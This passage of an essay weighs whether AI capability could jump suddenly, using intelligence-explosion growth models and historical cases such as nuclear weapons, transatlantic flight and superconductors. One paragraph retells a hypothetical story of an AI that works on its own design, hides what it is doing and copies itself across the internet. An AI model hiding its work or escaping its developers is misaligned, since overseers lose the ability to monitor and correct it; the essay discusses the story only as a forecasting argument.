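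AI progress could slow because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteenfold, and they needed vastly more people and money to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so.

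Bottlenecks are another problem. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Hardware also runs into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced, at best, linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess and Go, this depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo ratings used in both games are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

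Thorstad also challenged defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, grows exponentially, but it isn't clear that it measures intelligence. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which could become infinite if the machine became perfectly reliable at a fairly narrow set of tasks.

### Can the researchers multiply faster than the problems?

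Diminishing returns do not by themselves stop a feedback loop. They make each advance harder, but each advance also enlarges the AI workforce, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare them with a model in which A stands for the quality of AI software, λ (lambda) for how much extra research effort helps, and β (beta) for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, then

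growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort, so the condition for an explosion is r > 1.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI; the group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

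These figures are much less certain than they look. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The average λ is also above 1, but in the growth theory behind the model, as Ord explains it, λ should be no higher than 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time get in one another's way. Keeping r the same but lowering λ to 1 would delay the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23.

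Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew quickly throughout the years that produced the data, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. This would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Past data also cannot show that r will stay above 1, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The philosopher David Chalmers argued from Alan Turing's achievements that small differences in ability lead to large differences in the machines people design. Thorstad similarly objects that a pattern from the start of computing may not hold after many rounds of improvement.

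*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on an earlier study of returns to software research and finds that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

The model also leaves out bottlenecks, the most important of which may be the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the answer depends on whether experiments must grow to keep up with the largest AI systems. In the baseline model, they need not, and research labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could make up for a fixed supply of chips. In the alternative, they must, so labour can hardly replace computing power, and millions of extra AI researchers would be mostly idle without more chips. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear which assumption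 is right. Small experiments may reveal little about very large systems, but researchers already extrapolate from small systems to large ones and may get better at it.

Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better technology might help. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of the same chips, but this helps less and less while some essential tasks still need a person. Greater capability reduces the share of such tasks. In a simple example, raising the share of work that AI can speed up from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup of the whole process from ten times to a hundred. The paper's model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both uses of computing power, along with data,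 among the inputs that could weaken the feedback loop.

A tenfold limit would refute the claim that Thorstad criticizes, but it would not rule out the intelligence explosion that worries Chan and colleagues, which they define as the compression of years of progress into months or less. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes an intermediate position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

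The general rule about feedback loops is therefore a poor guide to this one. It was reasonable when nobody had measured the loop, but direct estimates, even bad ones, are now more relevant than comparisons with other loops. The rule would clearly fail for AI if software progress kept accelerating as AI took over more of the research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If progress instead sped up at first and then faded, the sceptics would be right. Estimating the returns properly would require knowing how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and most of that information is private.

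### An explosion without a jump

Even if the loop takes off, AI capability need not jump. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, then in 3.4, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Together, the nine doublings raise software quality 512-fold in about 17 months. At the original rate, the same progress would have taken about 40 months, so by AI Impacts' formula it arrives roughly 23 months early. That is far short of the ten years needed for even a moderate jump, and no single doubling is more than about four months early.

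Christiano pictures a similar process, in which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, another doubling of speed follows perhaps six months later, and the next takes three months. He expects AI's contribution to overtake that of human researchers while the two are close, not when AI is already thousands of times faster. However, he thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or could not, and then started using it when it was already very capable.

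Yudkowsky replies that a feedback loop can behave quite differently on either side of a critical value. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If they produce 1,001, which is about 0.2% more, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period.

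But the speed of a runaway reaction also depends on how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took three months and gained only 0.1%, AI would need about 173 years to double in quality. Crossing the critical value therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, which also requires large gains per round or very short rounds.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that for capability to become infinite by a fixed date, as in Bostrom's model, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for AI to complete infinitely many rounds before then. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halved the time to the next, the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and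 so on, and the speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never becomes infinite. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as machines replaced people, then settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off.

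The same minimum could make progress look more sudden to outsiders. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If training still took three months while research moved ten times as fast, each new model could contain about 30 months of progress at today's pace. Competition would not necessarily close the gap, because a rival three months behind would be about 30 months of progress behind. The slightly worse versions that Christiano expects would still exist, but perhaps only as experiments inside the company, where nobody else could learn from them.

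## What a counterexample can refute

Critics often answer gradualist arguments with examples of sudden jumps, especially nuclear weapons, and gradualists reply that these are exceptions. One genuine exception refutes the universal claim that technologies never jump, but not the statistical claim that they rarely do.

Karl Popper based his account of science on the fact that a single counterexample can refute a general claim. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, one black swan shows that not all swans are white, but no number of white swans could prove that they all are. Claims that something exists work the other way round, since failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, one sudden jump would prove the prediction that some future AI system will make one, but no number of years of smooth progress could refute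 it. Evidence can make a claim that jumps are rare more or less credible, but a single case can't settle it.

### Possible exceptions

An argument is deductively valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. A critic can therefore show that an argument is invalid just by describing one such situation, even if it is imaginary or improbable.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he was doing this by "exhibiting non-ruled-out models" in which a precursor has 95% of the code but far less than 95% of the impact. In one of his stories, a developer uses an AI internally for a dozen experiments. The next version works on its own design, hides what it is doing, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky complained that people treat a story like this as the foundation of his whole view and think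 that finding a flaw in it refutes him.

He is right about the logic. If a slightly worse version has nearly as much impact only most of the time, Christiano's conclusion also holds only most of the time. An improbable story is enough to refute the claim that precursors rule out a jump, but not the claim that a jump is unlikely, because a possible story can still have a probability of one in a million. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he was not claiming to have ruled it out.

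Yudkowsky went further and said he had trouble thinking of any clear case in which a precursor with 95% of the technology had even 10% of the impact. If such cases are that rare, the gradualist conclusion isn't even probable. But a list of striking exceptions to gradualism, such as Bitcoin, can't show that they are rare without a count of the cases in which precursors did have a large impact.

### How much one jump is worth

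Statisticians can measure how strongly an example supports one hypothesis over another by comparing how probable each hypothesis makes it. *Statistics, Foundations of* illustrates this with a medical test that is positive for 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people. A positive result is 47.5 times as probable if the patient is infected, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one forecaster thinks 1% of technologies jump at some point in their history, and another thinks 10% do. An example of a jump can be strong evidence for the second forecaster's estimate or no evidence at all, depending on how somebody found it.

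| What the forecasters learn | Probability if 1% jump | Probability if 10% jump | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of 1,000 technologies found at least one jump | 99.996% | Almost 100% | 1 to 1 |
| One jump in a random sample of 20 | 16.5% | 27.0% | 1.6 to 1 for the 10% view |
| No jumps in a random sample of 20 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 6.7 to 1 for the 1% view |
| A jump in a single technology picked beforehand | 1% | 10% | 10 to 1 for the 10% view |

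A search of 1,000 technologies would almost certainly find a jump at either rate, so a report that mentions only the success favours neither view. If the searcher adds that the other 999 technologies did not jump, the evidence overwhelmingly favours the 1% view and suggests that even 1% is too high.

Most real examples come from something between a blind pick and an exhaustive search. People suggest a technology because they have heard that it changed quickly, so technologies that jumped are more likely to come up. If p is the share of technologies that jump, and a jump makes a technology s times as likely to come up, then

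chance that a suggested technology jumped = sp ÷ (sp + 1 − p).

A jump in a suggested technology favours the 10% view by 5.7 to 1 when s is 10, but by only 1.8 to 1 when s is 100. Nobody knows the value of s for AI Impacts. The group's stated aim was to learn roughly how easy large jumps are to find, not how often they occur in a well-defined class. When it described its methods, it had around fifty suggestions that it had not started or not finished investigating.

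Each uneventful case is weak evidence, but there are a great many of them. If a technology picked beforehand does not jump, that favours the 1% view by only 1.1 to 1, so it takes about 24 such cases to cancel out one jump. In the follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano pointed to the steady, unsurprising progress in batteries, solar panels and microscopes, and argued that anyone who expects jumps in general should lose credibility with each uneventful year. This is fair as long as ten years without a jump in batteries are counted as one technology rather than ten.

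A few jumps in a fair sample can still be strong evidence against a low estimate. One jump in a random sample of 20 technologies would favour the 10% view over the 1% view by only 1.6 to 1, but two would favour it by 18 to 1. Sempere's list of 50 technologies comes closest to such a sample, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. Even if the other 47 had none, that would favour the 10% view by about 11 to 1. This is strong evidence against the claim that jumps are rare if "rare" means one technology in a hundred, but the word could also mean one in ten.

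### Counting the search as part of the evidence

*Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015) raises a difficulty for this approach: fishing for results or cherry-picking them does not alter likelihood ratios. That is true if the forecaster records only that a particular technology jumped, because the ratio is then 10 to 1 however the case was found.

The remedy is to count the search as part of the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), statistical hypotheses are probability distributions over possible sets of data. "This technology jumped" and "a search of 1,000 technologies found a jump" are different data, and the two hypotheses give them different probabilities.

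The rule for ending the search does not change the strength of the evidence. Suppose one researcher examines technologies in random order until finding one that jumped, which is the twentieth. Another decides beforehand to examine exactly twenty and also finds one jump. In both cases, the evidence favors the 10% view by 1.6 to 1. It becomes misleading only if the researchers leave out the nineteen technologies that did not jump.

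A forecaster's conclusion should depend on the starting odds as well as the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the 1% view should be almost evenly split after seeing a jump in a technology picked beforehand. If the same forecaster instead sees one jump in a random sample of 20 technologies, they should still favour the 1% view by 5.5 to 1.

Shah reached a starting estimate of about 5% for AI by supposing that one technology in 20, nuclear weapons, had this kind of sudden impact. A rate of 5% fits that record best, but the record is only 1.4 times as likely under a 5% rate as under a 10% rate, and only 2.3 times as likely as under a 1% rate. One exception in 20 is therefore a reasonable basis for a starting guess, but it doesn't justify much confidence in that guess.

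Shah also saw that selection can affect which claims people discuss. He imagined a random sentence generator producing the claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Knowing only that Alice is an American with a home, he would give this a chance of less than 10%, then raise it if he learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. The claim has to be random because if a person had made it, that might itself be a reason to take it seriously. The claim that AI capability will jump suddenly came from people who had reasons for it, so a forecaster has to judge those reasons as well as the base rate.

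### What makes a good counterexample

A historical jump counts against a gradualist argument about AI if it meets four conditions:

- The argument's premises really held in that case.
- People cared about the metric before it jumped.
- The case resembles AI in the respect on which the argument relies.
- Nobody selected the case because of its outcome.

A leap by a small team in a neglected field doesn't contradict Christiano's argument about crowded ones. But whether a field was neglected depends on how it is defined. When the Wright brothers first flew, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but if the field includes balloons and airships, many more were working on flight. A critic could define the field broadly to produce a counterexample, and a gradualist could define it narrowly to avoid one. Both should define it by a rule that doesn't depend on who succeeded.

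The condition about metrics excludes trivial ones, such as seltzer deliveries to one street. AI Impacts also avoided metrics that closely follow one already known to have jumped, because including both would count the same exception twice. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb probably jumps too.

The size of a jump can also depend on hindsight. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, discusses the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Later records show that steamship speeds were rising linearly, and at that rate steamships would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane's crossing time. At the time, their progress looked exponential, so a forecaster would have been wrong by far fewer years. The 500-year figure is the relevant one for arguments about how technology develops,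 but an argument about how far to trust trend forecasts should use the smaller error, because that is the one a forecaster would have made.

Whether a case resembles AI closely enough depends on what the argument takes from history. Richard Ngo, who also took part in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, listed three things we might learn from past technologies: deep similarities between fields, how rare great leaps of insight are, and which mistakes forecasters tend to make. The history of explosives could show how often a small group has an enormous insight, even though the physics of explosives may have nothing in common with intelligence. Bensinger replied that knowing how rare great insights are, or how forecasters usually err, would not have let anyone in 1800 predict how powerful a nuclear bomb would be. So a jump in explosive power is weak evidence about what AI will be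 able to do, even if it is good evidence about how research projects succeed.

Whether a result counts against gradualism can depend on how it was selected. Christiano counted a tenfold return on a laboratory demonstration as evidence against his view, but he also told Yudkowsky that such a return would not surprise him "in a given case that was selected for working well". The two remarks are compatible if the first refers to a demonstration that nobody singled out for its success. A gradualist who didn't say beforehand which demonstrations would count could dismiss every impressive one as selected.

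### Explaining exceptions away

Yudkowsky accused gradualists of doing something similar with past technologies. In his view, they treat competitive manufacturing as obviously comparable to AI but find a reason why each past jump isn't. He compared their rule to the claim that a coin "always comes up heads on Heady occasions", where people identify a Heady occasion partly by checking whether the coin came up heads. Such a rule is useless for predicting the next toss, and no result could refute it.

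However, scientists often have good reasons to keep a theory despite an observation that seems to contradict it. Popper's example was Uranus, which departed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it must be, and observers discovered Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who had predicted that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When it came in less developed ones, he argued, they made excuses that led to no new predictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a legitimate rescue of a theory lets scientists make new predictions that could turn out false.

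By this standard, it is legitimate to limit gradualism to metrics that people track. Christiano predicted that machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew, and said he could change his mind if it did not. Exempting technologies based on entirely new physics also yields a prediction, because it implies that technologies based on familiar physics will not jump. That is false as a strict rule, since the George Washington Bridge was a jump that needed no new physics. Shah avoids the problem by treating new physics only as a reason to raise his estimate of how likely a jump is.

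Even a legitimate exemption weakens the evidence for the rule, because it removes cases from the record that supports it. If the six jump-free performance measures in the survey by AI Impacts were a random sample, they would favour a 1% rate of large jumps over a 10% rate by only 1.8 to 1. They are somewhat stronger evidence than that, because the researchers were looking for trends likely to jump.

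The premise that a weaker version comes first is especially easy to defend in hindsight. Yudkowsky pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. To make the premise testable, a gradualist has to say how much earlier the precursor will appear and what it will be able to do. Christiano did so for one extreme case. He expected that if an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, another AI could have done it in a month years earlier.

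Defenders of the jump view can make their position just as hard to test. Yudkowsky expected world economic growth to stay on trend until AI suddenly killed everyone. He could still be right, but neither side can cite normal growth before then as evidence for its own view. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was welcome to make rival predictions, but that if he made none, he could not later claim to have been proved right.

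## Historical cases offered as counterexamples

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano asked people who expect a jump for their best historical examples. In the 2021 debate between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky listed nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and several AI systems, among others, and named humans and chimpanzees twice. He did not mention the superconductors of the 1980s, which may be harder for gradualists to explain than nuclear weapons or aeroplanes.

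### Nuclear weapons

The best explosives available in 1940 had about twice the power of TNT for their weight, and extrapolating from earlier progress would have predicted only a slight improvement. The first nuclear weapons, by Grace's figures, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT for their weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming that progress was exponential. A linear trend still gives more than 3,000 years. Both figures slightly understate the change, because they are based on the whole weight of a nuclear bomb but only the weight of the explosive material in earlier weapons.

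Physicists had been sceptical for a different reason. In September 1933, *The Times* reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Experimenters could already split atoms, but only by putting in far more energy than they got back. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report and soon realised that if a neutron could split an atom that then released two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that would work, and chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium at the end of 1938. Rutherford's pessimism was reasonable given the methods physicists were using, but he had no way to account for a method nobody had thought of yet.

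Szilard's chain reaction is the threshold effect that Yudkowsky compared to self-improving AI. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. One starting neutron then leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in all, and if k is below 1, this adds up to

total neutrons = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

The total number of neutrons is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the reaction continues or grows until something stops it, such as the fuel blowing itself apart. Raising k by 11%, from 0.9 to 0.999, multiplies the total by 100, and raising it another 0.1% removes the limit.

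A physicist who knows the formula can still predict the threshold. One divided by the total number of neutrons equals 1 − k, which falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team used a plot of this kind to predict when their reactor in Chicago would sustain itself, which it did in December 1942.

AI Impacts attributes the jump in the bomb's power more directly to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy than to the threshold. In the table in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), the richest chemical store of energy, compressed hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the poorest nuclear one holds more than 580,000. Uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so the first nuclear bombs could waste nearly all of that energy and still be thousands of times more powerful than any earlier bomb.

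Grace argues that the energy gap isn't a full explanation either. Jet-propelled cars can go much faster than cars with ordinary engines, but the first ones to take the speed record were only a little faster. The first nuclear weapons might also have been so inefficient that they were barely better than TNT. She thinks the chain reaction prevented this, because a bomb with too little fuel, or fuel that is too loosely contained, doesn't explode at all. She suggests that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones.

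A commenter on Grace's post disputed this. Low-grade plutonium can produce a "fizzle", in which the bomb blows itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that this small weapon was still very powerful for its weight, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make in the 1940s. Nobody in the exchange knew. If it would not have been easier, a weak bomb was possible in principle but would not have been a useful intermediate step.

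Gradualists reply that explosive power per unit of weight was not the most important metric. AI Impacts estimates that an additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920, and an equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* treats the case as some support for the idea that progress is continuous on the metrics people care about most.

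This reply depends on rather poor data. The cost of the atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks a pilot whether he knows how much his bomb cost. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate are for the raw explosive, without the casing or fuse, which makes conventional bombs look cheaper than they were. The comparison also leaves out delivery, which a general in 1945 would have cared about at least as much as the price of explosives. A B-29 bomber could carry about 10 tons, so matching the Nagasaki bomb with TNT would have taken some 2,000 flights instead of one.

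Gradualists can also reply that nuclear weapons did not meet the premises of Christiano's argument. He expects smooth progress in fields where many people have already spent a lot of money. Physicists began to think nuclear weapons plausible only in about 1939, and the United States then spent around $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) within a few years, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace suggests that physicists discovered fission late, when building the bomb was already worth an enormous sum. If they had discovered it in 1900, governments might have spent decades considering the bomb before they could afford it.

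Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly, but still a good one to the broader claim that a slightly worse version always comes first. A reactor did come before the bomb, but it produced hardly any power and is hard to count as a slightly worse bomb.

### The Wright Flyer and the Atlantic

Writers on technology often quote the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who dismissed heavier-than-air flight as impractical, "if not utterly impossible", shortly before the Wright brothers achieved it in 1903. But Newcomb's mistake did not come from gradualism. A gradualist would have expected the first aeroplane to be nearly useless, as it was. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, and the first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet.

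The jump in AI Impacts' survey came sixteen years later and on a different metric, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ships had always been the fastest way to cross, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. A gradualist extrapolating from the liners in 1918 would have expected another small improvement. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that this was 351 years ahead of the trend in passenger speed.

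Aeroplane speeds grew gradually, by roughly 9% a year from 1903 to 1919, when the bomber flew at 106 knots, or about 122 miles per hour. The best liners averaged about 30 miles per hour in 1909, so Grace reckons that a Wright Flyer with enough range to cross the ocean would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. None of this progress affected the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, at which point the record reflected all of it at once.

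The case shows how two steady trends can produce a jump. Suppose a new technology is improving faster than the old one on one measure but cannot compete until it reaches a minimum standard on another. By the time it reaches that standard, it may be far ahead on the first measure, and the longer this takes, the bigger the jump.

Gradualists can answer that the metric was badly chosen, since anyone who plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes would have seen the change coming. AI Impacts adds that shipping companies competed hard for the Atlantic speed record and improved it in small steps, while later aircraft set records less deliberately and in larger steps. It takes this as weak evidence that attention makes progress smoother. The 1919 flight fits that explanation poorly because many teams were competing for a large cash prize from the *Daily Mail*, although they were trying to complete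 the crossing and the speed record was a by-product.

The participants in the 2021 debate were more interested in what the Wright Flyer might correspond to in AI. In a session with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra said that on Christiano's view it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the neural network that made a striking advance in image recognition in 2012. She explained that new things do happen for the first time, but as poor prototypes that change the world only after a great deal of further investment. Commercial aviation took decades to develop after the Wrights' flights at Kitty Hawk. On this view, the kind of AI that will transform the world has already had its first prototype, which, like the Wright Flyer, was not immediately a huge event.

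Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright Flyer, which flew when previous machines had not, and compared the AI built so far to the earlier history of travel. People could later fit the Flyer into a story about transport and industry, but he doubted that anyone at the time could have used that story to predict it. He also denied that a jump requires radically new ingredients. The Flyer did not need "an unprecedented new kind of steel that floats", so he thought AGI could arrive abruptly even if it was built largely from familiar parts.

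Both comparisons fit the history of flight, because they concern different events. Yudkowsky is right that the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not simply 80% slower versions of the Flyer. Cotra is right that the first successful plane had little effect on how people travelled. Applying either lesson to AGI requires knowing how capable the first AGI will be, which the history of the Flyer can't show. Bensinger made this point in the same session, arguing that how bad a prototype is depends mostly on the technology's physical properties. He disagreed with people who thought that GPT-3 was already doing on a small scale what human brains do, but he thought they were at least looking at relevant evidence.

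### Superconductors above the supposed limit

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). They spent the following decades looking for materials that would work at higher temperatures. The record temperature had reached 22.3 K by 1973 and then stalled for more than a decade, according to *High-temperature superconductivity at 40* (Vishik and Pickett, 2026).

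A gradualist in 1985 would have predicted that the record temperature for superconductivity would keep rising by a fraction of a degree per year, and theory seemed to suggest even less. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity as the result of electrons interacting through vibrations in the material. Physicists understood their theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 K.

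In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller reported superconductivity at 35 K in a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. Less than a year later, another group found it at 93 K in a related ceramic containing yttrium. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the first discovery as a jump of 26 years of progress at the previous rate, and the second as a jump of 140 years. By 1993 the record was above 130 K.

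This case is difficult for gradualists because most of their usual explanations, such as a lack of effort or a neglected field, do not apply. Raising the superconducting transition temperature had been a central aim of the field since its beginning, and the competing teams included IBM, Bell Labs and Argonne National Laboratory, as well as groups in the Soviet Union, China and Japan. But the 93 K material came from a modest collaboration that APS's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* describes as a long shot. One of its members recalled that low-temperature laboratories seldom had thermometers calibrated above 25 K. The researchers confirmed their result by cooling the sample with liquid nitrogen, at 77 K, instead of liquid helium.

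Researchers had wrongly concentrated on metals and metal compounds, thinking that both oxygen and magnetism worked against superconductivity. Bednorz and Müller turned to metal oxides, which are often magnetic insulators. Thousands of contributors can smooth out progress only if their efforts are reasonably independent, but these researchers shared an assumption.

A gradualist can still point out that a weaker version came first, as Christiano's argument predicts. The 35 K ceramic beat the old record by about 12 degrees, a much smaller step than the next one. But it gave little warning, because it preceded the larger jump by only months and most of the field did not react to it in print until after that jump. Garisto (2023) reports that Bednorz and Müller's paper came out in June 1986 and received no citations for the rest of that year, then more than 1,000 in 1987.

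The better reply is that the temperature record jumped but its practical value grew slowly, as a gradualist would expect. After 1986, people expected magnetically levitated trains and lossless power lines to become commonplace. Forty years later, Vishik and Pickett write, those applications have yet to arrive, and medical scanners, particle accelerators and quantum computers still use the older kind of superconductor. Some of these machines gain nothing from a higher temperature, and in other cases replacing the existing equipment would not save money.

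The faster trend did not last either. At ordinary pressure, the record rose from about 35 K to over 130 K in the seven years to 1993. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Houston have since raised it to about 150 K. The three decades after 1993 therefore added less than a fifth as much as the seven years before.

The supposed limit also failed for materials that the 1957 theory does describe. The ceramics of 1986 and 1987 do not fit the theory, so a defender could say that it never applied to them. But since 2015, experimenters have found superconductivity at 200 K and then at 250 to 260 K in hydrogen compounds under enormous pressure, and these are conventional superconductors. The results are consistent with the theory but not with the limit that people had drawn from it. A theoretical argument that AI cannot pass some level deserves the same scrutiny, because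 even if the theory is sound, the limit may rest on assumptions about which designs anyone will try.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky gives more weight to human evolution than to the examples from technology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and their brains are still very similar. If a small difference in design meant a small difference in effects, chimpanzees would have a modest technological civilization. Using the terms of Christiano's argument, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than 10% of the environmental impact.

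Nobody has measured this jump in years of progress, and it isn't clear which metric to use. Population, tool use and control of the environment all changed enormously, but over very different periods. Stone tools hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so most of the early progress was extremely slow on a human timescale, and the change was sudden only by the standards of evolution.

Christiano again replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both but done little for their survival. He adds that natural selection does not favor traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while most of the benefit of passing on knowledge goes to the group. In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Shah gave the analogy of a student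 who has spent years on physics and may pick up abstract algebra very quickly when a physics problem requires it. Someone testing only algebra would see a sudden jump, even though the student had progressed steadily in physics, the actual aim.

If this is right, the human case has limited force, and Christiano states the limit in terms of probability. Suppose there is a probability q that evolution's changing targets would have produced a leap like ours even if intelligence improves smoothly with better design. The leap then has a probability of at least q on the smooth view and at most 1 on the jumpy view, so

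likelihood ratio in favour of the jumpy view ≤ 1 ÷ q.

The existence of humans can favour the jumpy view by at most 2 to 1 if q is 50%, but by as much as 20 to 1 if q is 5%. Yudkowsky objected that explanations that excuse the few awkward facts often don't deserve a high prior probability, which here means that q may be small.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Christiano had explained why evolution took so long to produce humans, but not why it could produce them at all. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. So a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce a mind that handles a vast range of new problems, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky concluded that some designs for minds generalize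 very widely and differ only slightly from designs that do not.

This shows that such designs exist, but not that AI developers will reach one before they have built many less general systems that are already valuable. Yudkowsky conceded that training neural networks on large amounts of data might follow a more gradual path than evolution did. Shulman doubted the premise of a special design. He saw no strong evidence in the history of the human brain for a fundamental innovation in its "software", as opposed to more hardware and gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture. If a bigger brain and better teaching account for most of the difference, the human case gives less reason to expect a sudden discovery in AI.

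In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) divided Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

On the first claim, Ngo considered why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation most favorable to Christiano's view, that simple changes would have been enough but did not evolve. Language, for example, is useless to the first animal that has it because it needs both a speaker and a listener. He gave 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are very complex and need other mental abilities to be in place first. He gave the remaining 40% to the possibility that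 culture becomes useful abruptly, once other abilities are already well developed.

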